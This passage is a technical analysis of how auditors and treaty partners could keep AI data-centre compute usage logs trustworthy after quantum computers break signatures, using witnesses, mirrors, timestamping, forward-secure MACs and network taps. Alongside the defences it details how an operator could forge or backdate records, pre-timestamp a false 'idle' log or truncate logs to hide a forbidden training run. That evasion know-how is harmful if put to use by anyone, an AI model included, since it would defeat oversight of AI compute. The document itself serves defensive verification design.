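The proof assumes that nobody can forge an honest witness's signature. After the break, an honest witness with a broken key is no more useful than a dishonest one, because a forger can add its cosignature to any head. F therefore has to include every witness whose signatures someone can forge.

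| Witnesses out of five that are dishonest or forgeable | Cosignatures needed to prevent a split view |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1 or 2 | 4 |
| 3 or 4 | 5 |
| 5 | No number is enough |

If all five witnesses use Ed25519, one advance in quantum computing moves the group from the first row to the last. Increasing the threshold only adds time. IonQ estimates that one attempt to recover a key would take 25.7 days on its planned machine. If each key took that long, a forger would need about 77 days to recover three keys and 129 days to recover all five.

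Giving witnesses different signature schemes limits the damage from a break in any one scheme. Suppose two witnesses use Ed25519 (based on elliptic curves), two use ML-DSA (lattices) and one uses SLH-DSA (hashes). If an attacker breaks Ed25519, they can forge two witnesses' cosignatures, but a four-of-five rule still prevents a split view. If they also break ML-DSA, only the SLH-DSA cosignature is still secure, so the auditor has to require all five. No head can then pass while any witness is offline.

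A witness can also sign with two schemes. Both IPng witnesses have an ML-DSA key and an Ed25519 key. Signing with both helps only if the auditor requires both signatures, because otherwise a forger will use whichever scheme is broken. Adding a second scheme later doesn't protect heads that the witness cosigned only with Ed25519.

### Using a witness's stored heads

Each witness has a database of heads that it checked before the signature scheme was broken, and forging the witness's signature does not change that database. TrustFabric warns that witnesses become useless if their signatures are forgeable, but this is true only for an auditor who sees just the signatures.

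If the regulator and the treaty partner hold different heads for the same number of records, and the operator blames a forger for one of them, the auditors can ask all five witnesses which root they stored for that number of records. An honest witness stored only one, so the table's thresholds also apply to these answers. A witness's answer still counts when its signing key is broken, as long as the answer reaches the auditors over a secure channel. With one dishonest witness, four matching answers settle the dispute.

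The auditors have to be sure that the answers come from the witnesses. An ordinary secure website is not enough, because a forger could imitate it with a false certificate. The auditors could instead send someone to collect a copy of a witness's database in person, or use a secret key that they agreed with that witness before the break. The witness protocol does not yet settle how auditors should retrieve heads from witnesses.

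The protocol requires a witness to keep only the latest head for each log, and that head still protects all the records it covers. But the protocol authenticates requests only by the signature on the head, so once signatures can be forged, anyone can submit a head in the operator's name. A forger could append one invented record and send the resulting head to an honest witness. The witness would save it and reject the operator's next genuine head as inconsistent. Older records would still be safe, but the witness could no longer show where the genuine log ended.

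Witnesses should therefore keep every head, along with the time it arrived. Meiklejohn and colleagues designed their witnesses to store lists of heads, at 112 bytes each including the log's signature. A year of heads from the data centre, at one a minute, would take about 59 megabytes.

A witness's database can also disappear. Google says it may reset its development witness without notice. IPng has committed to supporting its two witnesses until 21 December 2029 and updates its commitments once a year, but an audit of today's records could happen well after that date.

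A dishonest witness could alter its own database. The TrustFabric team's *Witness* software, according to its documentation, keeps heads in SQLite, an ordinary database format that anyone with control of the machine can edit. Before the break, a cosignature in someone else's files could expose such a change, but after it the witness could dismiss that cosignature as a forgery. Auditors can guard against both loss and alteration by collecting a copy of each witness's list every few months while signatures are still sound. Copies do not help if enough witnesses colluded from the start, which is a reason to avoid witnesses that share an owner.

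### Comparing heads between auditors

Two auditors can compare heads without a witness. A head's root and record count take 40 bytes, so a day's 1,440 heads total about 58 kilobytes. The auditors need a secure line to each other but no signature from the operator.

If the auditors' heads cover different numbers of records, the auditors need a consistency proof or the records themselves. An operator that has shown two versions of the log cannot produce a valid proof, but it might not reply. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) points out that an unanswered request leaves no tangible evidence against the log, and recommends that other participants make the same request.

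According to Treitz, the proposal for gossiping the heads of website certificate logs is now deprecated and nobody implemented it. Meiklejohn and colleagues blame the lack of adoption on designs that required major changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many participants or a blockchain. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed that routers, rather than users, collect and compare the heads that passed through them unencrypted. The auditors of a compute usage log have an easier task, because there may be only a few of them and they know who the others are. Even so, ten auditors would need 45 connections for every pair to compare heads directly.

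Auditors may also lie. Once signatures can be forged, a treaty partner could invent a log head, forge the operator's signature on it, and accuse the operator of cheating. Regular comparison limits this risk. If the regulator and the treaty partner both record every evening that their heads match, neither can easily produce a different head for that day years later.

### Full mirrors

The C2SP specification *tlog mirror* defines a mirror as a cosigner that stores a log's contents and makes them available to others. Meiklejohn and colleagues treat full copies of a log as the ground truth about what it contains. In the example with 500 missing chips on each side, a mirror of the regulator's version and a mirror of the treaty partner's version would together reveal all the missing records. A mirror can also recompute the root for any past size, so it does not need to have stored the head for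 that size.

Storage is affordable, since the data centre produces about 526 gigabytes a year if each record takes one kilobyte. Secrecy is harder, because a competitor or a foreign government could learn from the records how the operator uses its chips. The operator could give the mirror only the hashes of the records, which come to about 17 gigabytes a year. The mirror could still compute every root and find the positions where two versions differ, and the operator would reveal only the disputed records. The other records stay secret only if each one includes a random value, which prevents anyone from guessing its contents and checking the guess against the hash.

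A mirror's operator can alter its copy and rebuild the tree in minutes. The operator also signs a statement that it has stored the log, but a forger could imitate that signature. Auditors therefore need several mirrors under separate control. They should also check where each copy begins, because the specification lets a mirror start partway through a log.

### Public posting

An operator can instead post its log heads publicly, but the medium must show everyone the same heads. The operator's own website is unsuitable because it could serve one page to the regulator and another to the treaty partner.

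Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain. They estimate that posting 1,000 roots would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network, based on measured resource use and assumed prices. At that rate, the data centre could post a head every minute for about $3.30 a day. They argue that with a public blockchain, the parties to a dispute do not have to agree in advance on whom to trust.

The design identifies the poster by a blockchain account, which signs its posts with ECDSA. If two posts claim the same position, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. Once ECDSA signatures can be forged, a forger could post a false root from the operator's account just before the real one was due, and the operator's genuine post would then look like the fraud. Posts made before then avoid this problem as long as the blockchain's own history remains reliable. But a posted root does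 not contain the records, so someone must still keep them. An operator can also delay its posts to gain time to change records, unless somebody watches for gaps.

### Who could witness AI compute logs

Syta and colleagues recommend a large and varied group of witnesses. They suggest that certificate authorities could cosign one another's certificates, and that a country's banks could jointly witness the ledger of a national digital currency. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that certificate log operators could witness one another's logs, since they already have to be independent organisations. Similarly, data centre operators could witness their competitors' compute usage logs. Competitors have a reason to expose each other's cheating, although they might also share an interest in weak enforcement.

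Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain for logging AI agents' actions when the log must settle disputes between two organisations that have no neutral party in common. They say that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have agreed on an auditor beforehand. Members of a compute treaty could reach such an agreement by naming the witnesses in the treaty's text.

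A competitor or foreign government acting as a witness would see how many records there were, but not the records themselves. If every chip writes records on a fixed schedule, the witness could work out how many chips the operator has.

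## Dating a log head without trusting a signature

Witnesses and timestamping services put dates on log heads, but anyone who can forge their signatures can choose the date. To tell whether a log head dates from 2027 or from last week, an auditor then needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's signing key.

### Signed timestamps

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define the internet standard for signed timestamps, better known as RFC 3161. It works as follows:

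1. The client hashes its data, in this case a log head, and sends the hash to a timestamping authority, preferably with a random number.
2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It learns nothing else about the data.
3. It returns a token that contains the hash, a serial number, the time and the client's random number. It signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
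4. The client checks the signature and the hash, and uses its own clock or the random number to confirm that the reply is new.

The token gives the time to the second or finer. The auditor has to trust that the authority's clock was right, that the authority was honest and that nobody else could use its key.

Suppose that in June 2031 an operator writes a false log showing its chips idle for all of 2030. It recovers the authority's private key from the public key, puts the hash of the false log head in a token, dates the token 31 December 2030 and signs it. The token passes every check because it is the same kind of token the authority would have produced that day.

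Retiring the key early does not prevent forgery. Under the standard, tokens issued before an authority retired an uncompromised key remain valid, so a forger only has to choose a date before the retirement. If the authority declares the key compromised, no token signed with it can be trusted under the standard, so an honest operator loses its genuine timestamps too.

Adams and colleagues suggest two ways to tell genuine tokens from backdated ones. The authority can keep a list of every token it issued, and a forged token would not be on it. The standard does not require such a list, and the auditor would have to obtain it through a channel that a forger could not imitate. Alternatively, the client can get tokens from two authorities, but this helps only if the forger cannot break the second authority's signature scheme. Adams and colleagues also advise timestamping each token again before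 its signature becomes unreliable.

### Linking timestamps in a chain

Ten years before that standard, Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a service that could not issue a false date even if it tried. Their solution puts part of each client's request into the next client's certificate:

```
certificate_n = (n, time_n, client_n, hash_n, link_n)
link_n        = (time_(n-1), client_(n-1), hash_(n-1), H(link_(n-1)))
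```

The service signs certificate n and sends it to client n. After the next request, it also tells client n who made that request. Anyone who doubts client n's date can ask client n+1 for its certificate, which must contain client n's hash. They can continue checking along the chain in either direction.

A dishonest service cannot backdate a document by inserting it into the chain, because other clients already hold certificates from the earlier date. Inserting the document without changing those certificates would take a hash collision. The service also cannot postdate a document, because the certificate would need hashes from requests that have not arrived yet.

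Haber and Stornetta point out that these limits do not depend on digital signatures. With the signature, any forgery requires the service's help. The remaining attack is to invent a chain of false neighbours long enough that a suspicious auditor gives up checking. Once quantum attack breaks the signature scheme, anyone can do this, not only the service. The auditor therefore needs at least one value in the chain that a forger could not have invented.

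The same paper describes a second scheme, which fails once an attacker can forge signatures. The document's hash determines a random-looking choice of clients, and each of them signs the hash together with the time. Even if 90 per cent of all clients are dishonest, the chance that 500 chosen clients are all dishonest is less than 1 in 10^22, but the attacker can forge all 500 signatures.

### Surety's newspaper notices

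Surety, a timestamping company where Stornetta worked, supplied the missing value by printing it in a newspaper. According to Surety's *Our Technology*, the customer sends only the hash of a file. The company combines hashes that arrive together into a Merkle tree and adds the result to a hash chain. Once a week it publishes the chain's latest value in *The New York Times*. An auditor can check a customer's timestamp without Surety's help, using only the timestamp and the printed value.

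Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* says that the times in the timestamps come from NIST. But the newspaper shows only that the file existed before the issue's date. The day of that week on which the file arrived appears only in Surety's records, so a dishonest Surety could have backdated a file by up to a week.

*Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, another abstract by the inventors Haber and Stornetta, lists the method's two requirements as one-way hash functions and reliable access to certain hash values. Libraries around the world keep the newspaper, so a forger would have to alter a great many copies. After the break, an auditor should check paper or microfilm, because a forger could imitate the newspaper's website.

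### Guardtime's hash calendar

The Estonian company Guardtime offers finer times. Buldas, Kroonmaa and Laanoja, in *Keyless Signatures' Infrastructure* (2013), describe how its service works:

1. A server near the customer collects hashes, builds a small Merkle tree and passes the root up to larger servers, which do the same.
2. Every second, a central group of servers combines everything into one worldwide tree.
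3. The servers add that tree's root as a new leaf of a permanent tree, the hash calendar, which grows on one side only.
4. The company periodically publishes the calendar's root in widely read media.

The worldwide tree has 50 levels, enough for about 10^15 requests a second. In the calendar, a leaf's position gives its time. For example, in a calendar that has run for eight seconds, numbered 0 to 7, suppose the path from the root to a leaf goes right, left, right. With 1 for right and 0 for left, the path is 101, which is binary for 5, so the leaf belongs to second 5. Nobody can change the time without moving the leaf, which would change the root. After ten years the calendar would have about 316 million leaves, but the path to any one of them would need at most 29 hashes.

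These times are accurate only if the central servers add one leaf per second by a correct clock. In tests the clocks drifted by less than four milliseconds, but the root printed in a newspaper cannot be used to confirm individual seconds. Guardtime could in principle rebuild the part of the calendar that it has not yet published, though customers' servers fetch copies of the calendar and could detect this. Once the root is in print, backdating would require breaking the hash function, and Buldas and colleagues cite proofs of this for trees of limited size.

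The service still uses keys to authenticate people and servers, but a published timestamp does not depend on them. A customer must wait for the next publication to get the full path from a log head to a printed root. If signatures fail during that wait, the customer can rely only on Guardtime's word and copies of the calendar. The operator should collect the full path as soon as it exists and give it to the auditor.

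### OpenTimestamps and Bitcoin

OpenTimestamps replaces the newspaper with Bitcoin's blockchain. The developer Peter Todd describes the steps in the announcement of its first public release:

1. The client sends a hash of the log head to public servers.
2. Once a second, the servers combine the hashes they have received into a Merkle tree and give its root to a calendar server, which promises to have it timestamped.
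3. The calendar server puts a hash that covers many such roots into a Bitcoin transaction.
4. A miner, one of the participants who compete to extend the blockchain, adds the transaction to a block. Another Merkle tree connects it to the block's 80-byte header, which includes the time.
5. The client downloads the missing hashes, which complete the path from the log head to the header.

The first reply takes about a second, and the blockchain confirms the timestamp within a few hours. To check the timestamp, the auditor repeats the hash operations and compares the result with the block header. Todd considers the header's time very likely accurate to within two or three hours, even if a sizeable minority of miners lie, and almost certainly accurate to within a day.

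Until the client completes the last step, the timestamp depends on the calendar server. By default the client uses two calendars in case one disappears. According to slides from the free software conference SFSCON (2025), dozens of companies use the system.

An auditor should reject proofs that shorten a hash. One of Todd's examples cuts the file's SHA-256 hash to 160 bits with an older function, RIPEMD-160, which leaves only 80 bits of security against collisions. The examples from the calendar servers use SHA-256 throughout.

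| Method | Time resolution | Who the auditor trusts for the date | Signatures the date depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 3161 | One second or finer | The authority | The authority's |
| Haber and Stornetta's chain, unpublished | The gap between neighbouring requests | Other clients who kept their certificates | The service's, to rule out an invented chain |
| Surety | One week from the newspaper, finer from Surety's records | Newspaper archives, and Surety within the week | None, once the value is in print |
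| Guardtime | One second | Archives of the published roots, and Guardtime between publications | None, once the root is in print |
| OpenTimestamps | Two or three hours | Bitcoin's miners | None, once the proof is complete |

### Bitcoin's block order and Grover's algorithm

Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to authorize spending, but not to decide the order of blocks. A miner adds a block by varying its header until the header's hash falls below a target, which takes about 2^79 attempts on average. Each header contains the hash of the previous one, so replacing an old block means repeating the work for that block and every block after it. At one block every ten minutes, a year adds 52,560 blocks, so replacing a year-old block would take about 2^95 attempts. The attacker would also have to catch up with the blocks that honest miners added in the meantime.

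The calendar server signs the transaction that carries its hash. The auditor does not need to check that signature, because the proof consists only of hashes. After a quantum attack breaks the signature scheme, a thief could steal the server's coins and interrupt its service, but could not move an old transaction into a different block.

Grover's algorithm gives a quantum miner little help. At a difficulty of 2^79, it needs about 6 × 10^11 sequential rounds to find a block. To finish in ten minutes, a single machine would have to complete each round in about a nanosecond. Dallaire-Demers estimates that each round takes about 300,000 T gates, a basic operation that is resource-intensive on an error-corrected machine. Spreading the search over many machines to meet the deadline would take about 10^23 physical qubits and 10^25 watts, several hundred trillion times the roughly 15 gigawatts the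 existing network uses.

*Quantum Horizon* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by estimating the speed of one machine. Even with gates running at an optimistic 100 gigahertz, a quantum computer would do about a tenth of the work of one modern mining chip. At that rate, matching the whole network would take about 41 million quantum computers. An attacker rewriting old blocks in secret has no deadline for any single block, but must average less than ten minutes per block to catch up.

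### What a signature break could do to mining

A signature break could weaken Bitcoin's block order indirectly. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins in an early type of address that exposes the public key. They estimate that up to 2.3 million dormant coins across all address types could be vulnerable to a quantum attacker. They also note that a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence as well as its security. Miners earn bitcoins, so if thefts caused the price to collapse, many would switch off their machines. Less computing power would then protect later blocks, and an attacker could buy the idle machines cheaply.

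Suppose mining power falls to a tenth of its former level, and an attacker acquires machines with half the former power. To replace a block made a year before the collapse, the attacker must redo a year of work that was done at full power, while the remaining miners keep extending the real chain. This would take two and a half years. A block made after the collapse has much less work behind it, and the attacker could replace one that is a day old in about six hours. So a log head anchored a year before the collapse is still well protected, but a new one is not.

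An auditor can remove most of this risk by saving block headers while the network is healthy. A year of headers takes about 4.2 megabytes. If a saved header matches the end of the proof, the log head existed before the auditor saved the header, whatever happens to mining later. Many other people also keep copies of the headers, which makes it hard to forge an old block without being noticed.

The blockchain might also split. Babbush and colleagues expect disputes over what to do with vulnerable dormant coins, and any change to Bitcoin's rules could leave two competing versions of the chain. Both would contain every block from before the split, so old timestamps would remain valid on either. The operator and the auditor would need to agree on which version to use for new timestamps, or use both.

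None of this applies to blockchains that order their blocks by signatures. Ethereum, for example, relies on votes that its validators sign with elliptic-curve keys. *Quantum Disruption* (2025) describes an attacker who uses recovered validator keys to fabricate a majority, or forges signatures to confirm a false ledger state. Such an attacker could write an alternative history with old dates without repeating any work.

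This weakens the cheap public posting that Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend for AI agents' logs. They tested it on Base Sepolia, a test version of a low-cost network built on Ethereum. When they compare anchors, they list only one trust assumption for the blockchain, which is that it keeps running. After the break, the auditor would also need a copy of the relevant blocks made before the break.

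### Proving that a log was made after a date

Publishing a log head in a newspaper or a blockchain block can show that the head existed before a certain date. An operator could still exploit this method by preparing records in advance, because it doesn't show that the log was new at the time.

Suppose the operator can set a chip's clock. In January it sets chip 42's clock to June, leaves the chip idle for a week and stores the records, which carry genuine signatures and June dates. In June it uses the chip for a forbidden training run, throws away the real records and submits the stored ones. The log head for each day in June reaches a Bitcoin block on time, so publication does not expose the substitution.

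To prevent this, each record has to include a public value that nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of the latest Bitcoin block. A record that contains the hash of a June block cannot have been made in January of that year. The chip can accept the value from the operator, because the operator can't supply a hash that does not exist yet. A calendar date does not work, since anyone can write it in advance.

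The idea is almost as old as digital timestamping. Haber and Stornetta observed that if time can pass between writing a document and timestamping it, a timestamp can only rule out backdating. If timestamping is part of creating the document, it can limit the date in both directions. Their example was a telephone exchange that includes information from the previous call in the record of each new one. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes* (1998), give a version for signed documents:

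1. The signer has a new random number timestamped.
2. The signer adds that timestamp to the document and signs both.
3. The signer has the signature timestamped.

The signature must have been made between the two timestamps. The auditor of a usage log can date a log head by the same reasoning, and the head does not need to be signed.

If only the first record of the day contains the public value, the day's Merkle root must be newer than that value, but the other records could be older because each of their hashes covers only its own record. A hash chain is slightly better because every later chain value must also be newer than the public value, but someone could still have written the later records in advance. Every chip should therefore put the latest public value in every record. At 32 bytes per record, this adds about 46 megabytes a day for 10,000 chips.

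A record can contain a current value and still be false. An operator who can forge chip 42's signature could take the stored January records, insert June values and sign them again.

### Bracketing one day's log head

Suppose the data centre wants to date its log for 3 March 2027. Every record includes the hash of the newest Bitcoin block, and the last head of the day covers that day's 1.44 million records as well as all earlier ones. Block A is the newest block when the day begins, and block B contains the timestamp for the day's last head:

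```
2 March, 23:52   time in the header of block A
3 March, 00:00   first records of the day, containing the hash of block A
4 March, 00:00   last head of the day; the operator sends it to OpenTimestamps
4 March, 02:10   time in the header of block B
8 March          a newspaper prints a value that also covers the head
```

An auditor in 2035 can check the dates without using any signature:

1. Take one of the day's first records and find the hash of block A inside it.
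2. Use an inclusion proof to check that the record is under the day's last head.
3. Repeat the hash operations in the OpenTimestamps proof, which lead from that head to block B.
4. Compare both headers with copies that several independent parties saved before the break.

If each header's time may be wrong by up to three hours, the head was made in the 32 hours and 18 minutes between 20:52 on 2 March and 05:10 on 4 March. Without block B, the newspaper would still prove that the head existed by 8 March. An auditor who received the headers as they appeared and timed them with a reliable clock could ignore the three-hour allowances.

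The window is shorter for a single record. If the record contains the hash of a Bitcoin block from 14:50, it can't have been written before then. If the operator also timestamps its log heads every ten minutes, a hash covering the record will usually be in a Bitcoin block within a few hours, which sets the latest possible time.

Suppose the operator wants to replace the whole day's log in 2031, when it can forge every signature. It can put the hash of block A into the false records, since that hash is still public. But block B does not contain the false head, and the operator cannot add it without replacing the block and changing everyone's saved copies. The hash of block A inside the log therefore does not protect against backdating, so the auditor needs both dates.

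The operator could avoid this problem by preparing the false log at the time. Haber and Stornetta thought that routine timestamping would protect many business documents because a company usually does not know in advance which ones will later look incriminating, but an operator planning a forbidden training run does know. Every night it could timestamp two log heads, one for the true records and one for a version in which the chips are idle, and years later reveal whichever suits it. Todd similarly warns that someone who knew what would matter later could have timestamped two conflicting versions of a chat log.

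If the operator timestamped two versions of the log, both heads would have genuine dates. An auditor shown one head would have no way to find the other, because OpenTimestamps receives only hashes and keeps no list of which ones belong to which log. To rule out a second version, the operator has to commit to one head per day in a place where others would notice a second head. It could print the head in a newspaper notice under the log's name, or send it to witnesses who store it.

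## Authenticating records without public-key signatures

A dated log head shows that records existed by a certain day, but not that a particular chip wrote the records attributed to it. The chip's signature normally identifies the source, but an operator with a quantum computer can forge it. An auditor can instead establish where a record came from by sharing a secret key with the chip or by copying the record's hash before the operator can change the record.

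### Keyed hashes with a changing key

A message authentication code (MAC) is a hash of some data together with a secret key. The chip attaches this value, called a tag, to the record. An auditor with the same key recomputes the tag and checks that it matches. Shor's algorithm derives a private key from a public one, so it doesn't apply to a MAC, which has no public key. Grover's algorithm could search for a 256-bit key, but it would need about 2^128 rounds.

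If the key never changes, an intruder who extracts it from the chip in June can write new tags for every record since January. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, prove the security of a remedy that they first proposed in 1997. The logging machine replaces its key at the end of each period and erases the old one. With a hash as the rule for changing keys, the method is:

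```
tag_i   = MAC(K_j, i, record_i)     for record i, written in period j
K_(j+1) = H(K_j)                    then erase K_j
```

An intruder who obtains K_5 can compute K_6 and all later keys. To get K_4, they would have to find an input whose hash is K_5, which is infeasible even with a quantum computer. The number i in each tag makes it possible to detect whether someone has moved a record or removed one from the middle. In Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, the machine also ends each period with an extra record giving the number of records it wrote.

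Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, combine the changing key with a hash chain. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the formulas. Leaving out encryption and numbering from 1, they are:

```
Y_i     = H(Y_(i-1), record_i)
Z_i     = MAC(A_i, Y_i)
A_(i+1) = H("Increment Hash", A_i)      then erase A_i
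```

Y_i is the chain value, and the tag Z_i covers record i and everything before it. Suppose an intruder takes over chip 42 just after the chip has written record 3 and holds only the key A_4. Changing record 2 from "busy" to "idle" changes Y_2 and Y_3, so the intruder would need new tags made with A_2 and A_3, which no longer exist. The intruder can still write anything as record 4, because the chip holds A_4.

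The full design also encrypts each record under a key computed from A_i and the record's type. Whoever holds the starting key, A_1, can give other people keys that let them read certain types of record but not change any. A data centre operator could use this to show a treaty partner how busy its chips were without revealing customers' job names. The hash functions and ciphers that Schneier and Kelsey suggested include SHA-1 and DES, which are now too weak, so a new log would need SHA-256 or SHA-384 and AES-256.

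To check a record late in the log, the auditor must hash forward from the starting key. *Even More Practical Secure Logging* notes that this can take millions of steps in a log that changes its key often, and describes tree-based key generators that let an auditor jump ahead to later keys. A chip that writes a record every ten minutes uses only 52,560 keys a year, which an ordinary computer can compute in well under a second.

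Schneier and Kelsey call the logging machine "untrusted", but they expect it to record events correctly until an intruder takes it over. With a compute usage log, however, the data centre operator owns the machine from the first day. Kelsey warned, in a message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. The key must therefore sit inside the chip, where the operator cannot read it, and genuine firmware must control its use.

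### Delivering the starting key

The chip and the auditor may still use public-key cryptography to agree on the starting key. In Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, the logging machine chooses the key, signs it and sends it to a trusted server in a message that only the server's private key can open. They suggest RSA or ElGamal for the encryption, and Shor's algorithm breaks both.

An operator could record that message in 2027, recover the server's private key in 2031 and read the starting key. It could then compute every later key and rewrite four years of records with correct tags. Erasing old keys on the chip does not prevent this, because the operator can recompute them from the starting key.

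For machines without a network connection, Schneier and Kelsey have couriers carry the messages on diskettes. A data centre's auditor could load a starting key into each chip by cable before delivery. The keys for 10,000 chips would total only 320 kilobytes.

Anyone who steals the auditor's list of keys can forge records for every chip on it. The auditor can limit the damage by erasing old keys too. After checking March's records and storing the log head, it can replace each chip's starting key with the key for 1 April. Someone who steals the list in May then cannot forge records dated March.

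### The truncation attack

Ma and Tsudik point out that neither design protects the end of an unfinished log. An intruder who takes over chip 42 after record 4 can delete records 3 and 4 and hand over only records 1 and 2. Both have correct tags, so the log appears to end at record 2. The intruder can't write a false record 3, because the chip has erased A_3, but cutting the log short may be enough to hide a training run.

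They also describe an attack on auditors who check only the newest tag, as Schneier and Kelsey's procedure allows. Suppose the auditor has received records 1 to 100, and an intruder takes over after record 199:

1. The intruder changes record 150 and recomputes the chain values from there on.
2. It cannot compute new tags for records 150 to 199, so it leaves the old ones in place.
3. From record 200 it has the current key, so it writes correct tags on the altered chain.

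The chain is consistent and the newest tag is correct, so an auditor who checks only those accepts the log. Checking every tag will reveal the change, because the old tag on record 150 no longer matches.

To stop truncation, Ma and Tsudik fold all the tags into one running tag:

```
m_i     = H(m_(i-1), MAC(A_i, record_i))
A_(i+1) = H(A_i)
```

After each step the chip erases A_i, m_(i-1) and the separate tag for record i. An intruder would need m_2 to cut off records 3 and 4, but nobody can compute m_2 from m_4.

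The running tag also saves space. Schneier and Kelsey's design adds at least 64 bytes to each record if its hashes and tags are 256 bits long, which comes to about 34 gigabytes a year for the data centre in the running example. One running tag for each of the 10,000 chips takes 320 kilobytes. But the auditor has to process all of a chip's records to check a single one. Storing the separate tags as well would make the truncation attack possible again, since anyone could combine the first two into m_2. Ma and Tsudik refer to an extension of their scheme that prevents this.

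The repair works against an intruder who arrives late, but an operator that has held the log from the start could copy m_2 while it was current and present it years later with only records 1 and 2. To prevent this, either the chip has to keep the running tag where the operator cannot copy it, or the auditor has to know how many records to expect. Ma and Tsudik consider a fixed schedule impractical for most logs, which record events as they happen. But a usage log already follows a fixed schedule, so an auditor who expects 144 records a day from chip 42 would notice if some were missing.

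Ma and Tsudik's scheme also protects the log as a whole. The logging machine registers its starting keys with a trusted server and writes a fixed first record, so nobody can delete the entire log and claim it never existed. When the log ends, the machine writes a closing record and erases its last key. A log without a closing record may have ended because somebody interfered.

### When the auditor can forge records

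An auditor who holds the starting key can compute every later key, and so can tag false records just as the chip would. A regulator with this key that wanted to accuse an honest operator could change chip 42's record from "idle" to "busy" and compute a correct tag. A guilty operator could claim that the regulator had done this. A judge or treaty partner could not tell from the tag who was lying.

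*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate the ability to write a log from the ability to check it, and Ma and Tsudik describe a version of their running tag that uses signatures. Both approaches fail under quantum attack if the signatures are classical. Changing the private key after every record gives no protection, because a quantum computer can recover the first private key from the public key and derive the rest from it.

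One way to keep the MAC is to give each auditor a different starting key. Ma and Tsudik's chip keeps two running tags over the same records, one for an ordinary auditor and one for a trusted server. The auditor can forge the first tag but not the second. With only two keys, a mismatch shows that someone has cheated but not who. Suppose a regulator, a treaty partner and an independent inspectorate each hold a key, and everyone accepts a record if at least two of its three tags are correct. No single auditor can then forge a record, or discredit a genuine one by claiming that its tag is wrong, but any two working together can.

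Schneier and Kelsey suggest splitting the starting key among several machines, so that a certain number of them must combine their shares to recover it. This prevents forgery only until the first check, because whoever combines the shares then has the whole key.

They also propose that the logging machine announce in advance the number of records it will write, N. The server then computes the final key A_N, keeps it and erases the starting key. They say that someone who later breaks into the server can close the log but not alter earlier records. This is true only if someone else can still check the earlier tags, because the server can check only the last one, and anyone who has A_N can compute a correct last tag for an altered chain.

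Another approach is to lock the starting key inside a device that takes a record and its tag and outputs only "correct" or "incorrect". The auditor can then check tags but not make them. The operator must trust that the device keeps no hidden copy of the key for the auditor, and the auditor must trust that its results are correct. Such trust may be realistic between a company and its own government. For rival states, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* advises against relying on any chip that both sides must trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

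Fixing the tags early is a better answer to the objection. Each night the operator computes a log head that covers the day's records and their tags, and publishes it in a newspaper or Bitcoin's blockchain to establish its date. If the regulator later forges a record from that day, the log head will not cover the forged tag. A false record therefore needs both a correct tag, which the operator cannot make, and a place under the operator's log head, which the regulator cannot provide. The two would have to work together, unless the operator extracts the key from the chip.

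Once a day's head has a date, the auditor can even publish the key for that day, so that anyone can check the tags. The chip has to derive its tagging keys separately, because publishing A_i would reveal every later key:

```
tagging key for day j = H("tag", A_j)
A_(j+1)               = H("next", A_j)
```

Outsiders also need to know that each published key is the right one. The auditor can compute a year of tagging keys in advance, put them in a Merkle tree and publish the root before the year begins, then publish each key with an inclusion proof. If a correct tag is covered by a log head dated before the key's publication, it must have come from the chip or from someone who already held the chip's secret.

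### Network taps with two recorders

Schneier and Kelsey write that a logging machine with a constant, fast and reliable connection to a trusted machine can send each record there immediately. They mention the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer to keep a log that an intruder could not erase. Data centres have fast connections, but the operator and the auditor may not agree on a machine to trust, in which case each can keep a copy.

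Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a device that does this for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre:

1. The traffic passes through the device at a point where it is no longer encrypted for the outside network.
2. A processor that the auditor trusts computes one hash for each group of frames, the small packets in which data travels over a network. It hashes their contents but not their addresses.
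3. The hashes leave on a dedicated optical fibre. A splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides the light between two fibres, sends identical hashes to the operator and the auditor.
4. Each side stores the hashes and dates them by its own clock as they arrive.
5. The operator keeps the original data. It recomputes the hashes to confirm that they are correct and that the auditor receives nothing else.

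The hashes pass through the operator's relay on their way to the auditor. The relay could alter them, so a second splitter sends the relay's output back to the auditor's processor for comparison.

The hashes reach the auditor over a fibre connected to the device, so the auditor knows where they came from without a signature. The auditor's copies, like the log heads a witness stores, remain good evidence after a quantum attack breaks public-key signatures.

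This log records what crossed the data centre's boundary, not how busy each chip was. To infer chip use from the log, the auditor picks a stored hash at random and asks the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks the data against the hash and repeats the declared computation. If enough of these checks succeed, the auditor can conclude that the chips had no time left for undeclared work. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the boundary only make it harder to take out the results of hidden work and do not directly prevent the work itself.

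A group of frames can contain parts of several conversations, so the operator needs an index. Suppose each hash covers 150 frames, each frame carries one token (a word or part of a word), and the AI system sends a 120-token answer in one conversation followed by a 70-token answer in another. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the operator has to produce both conversations to account for it.

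### Storage for 100,000 GPUs

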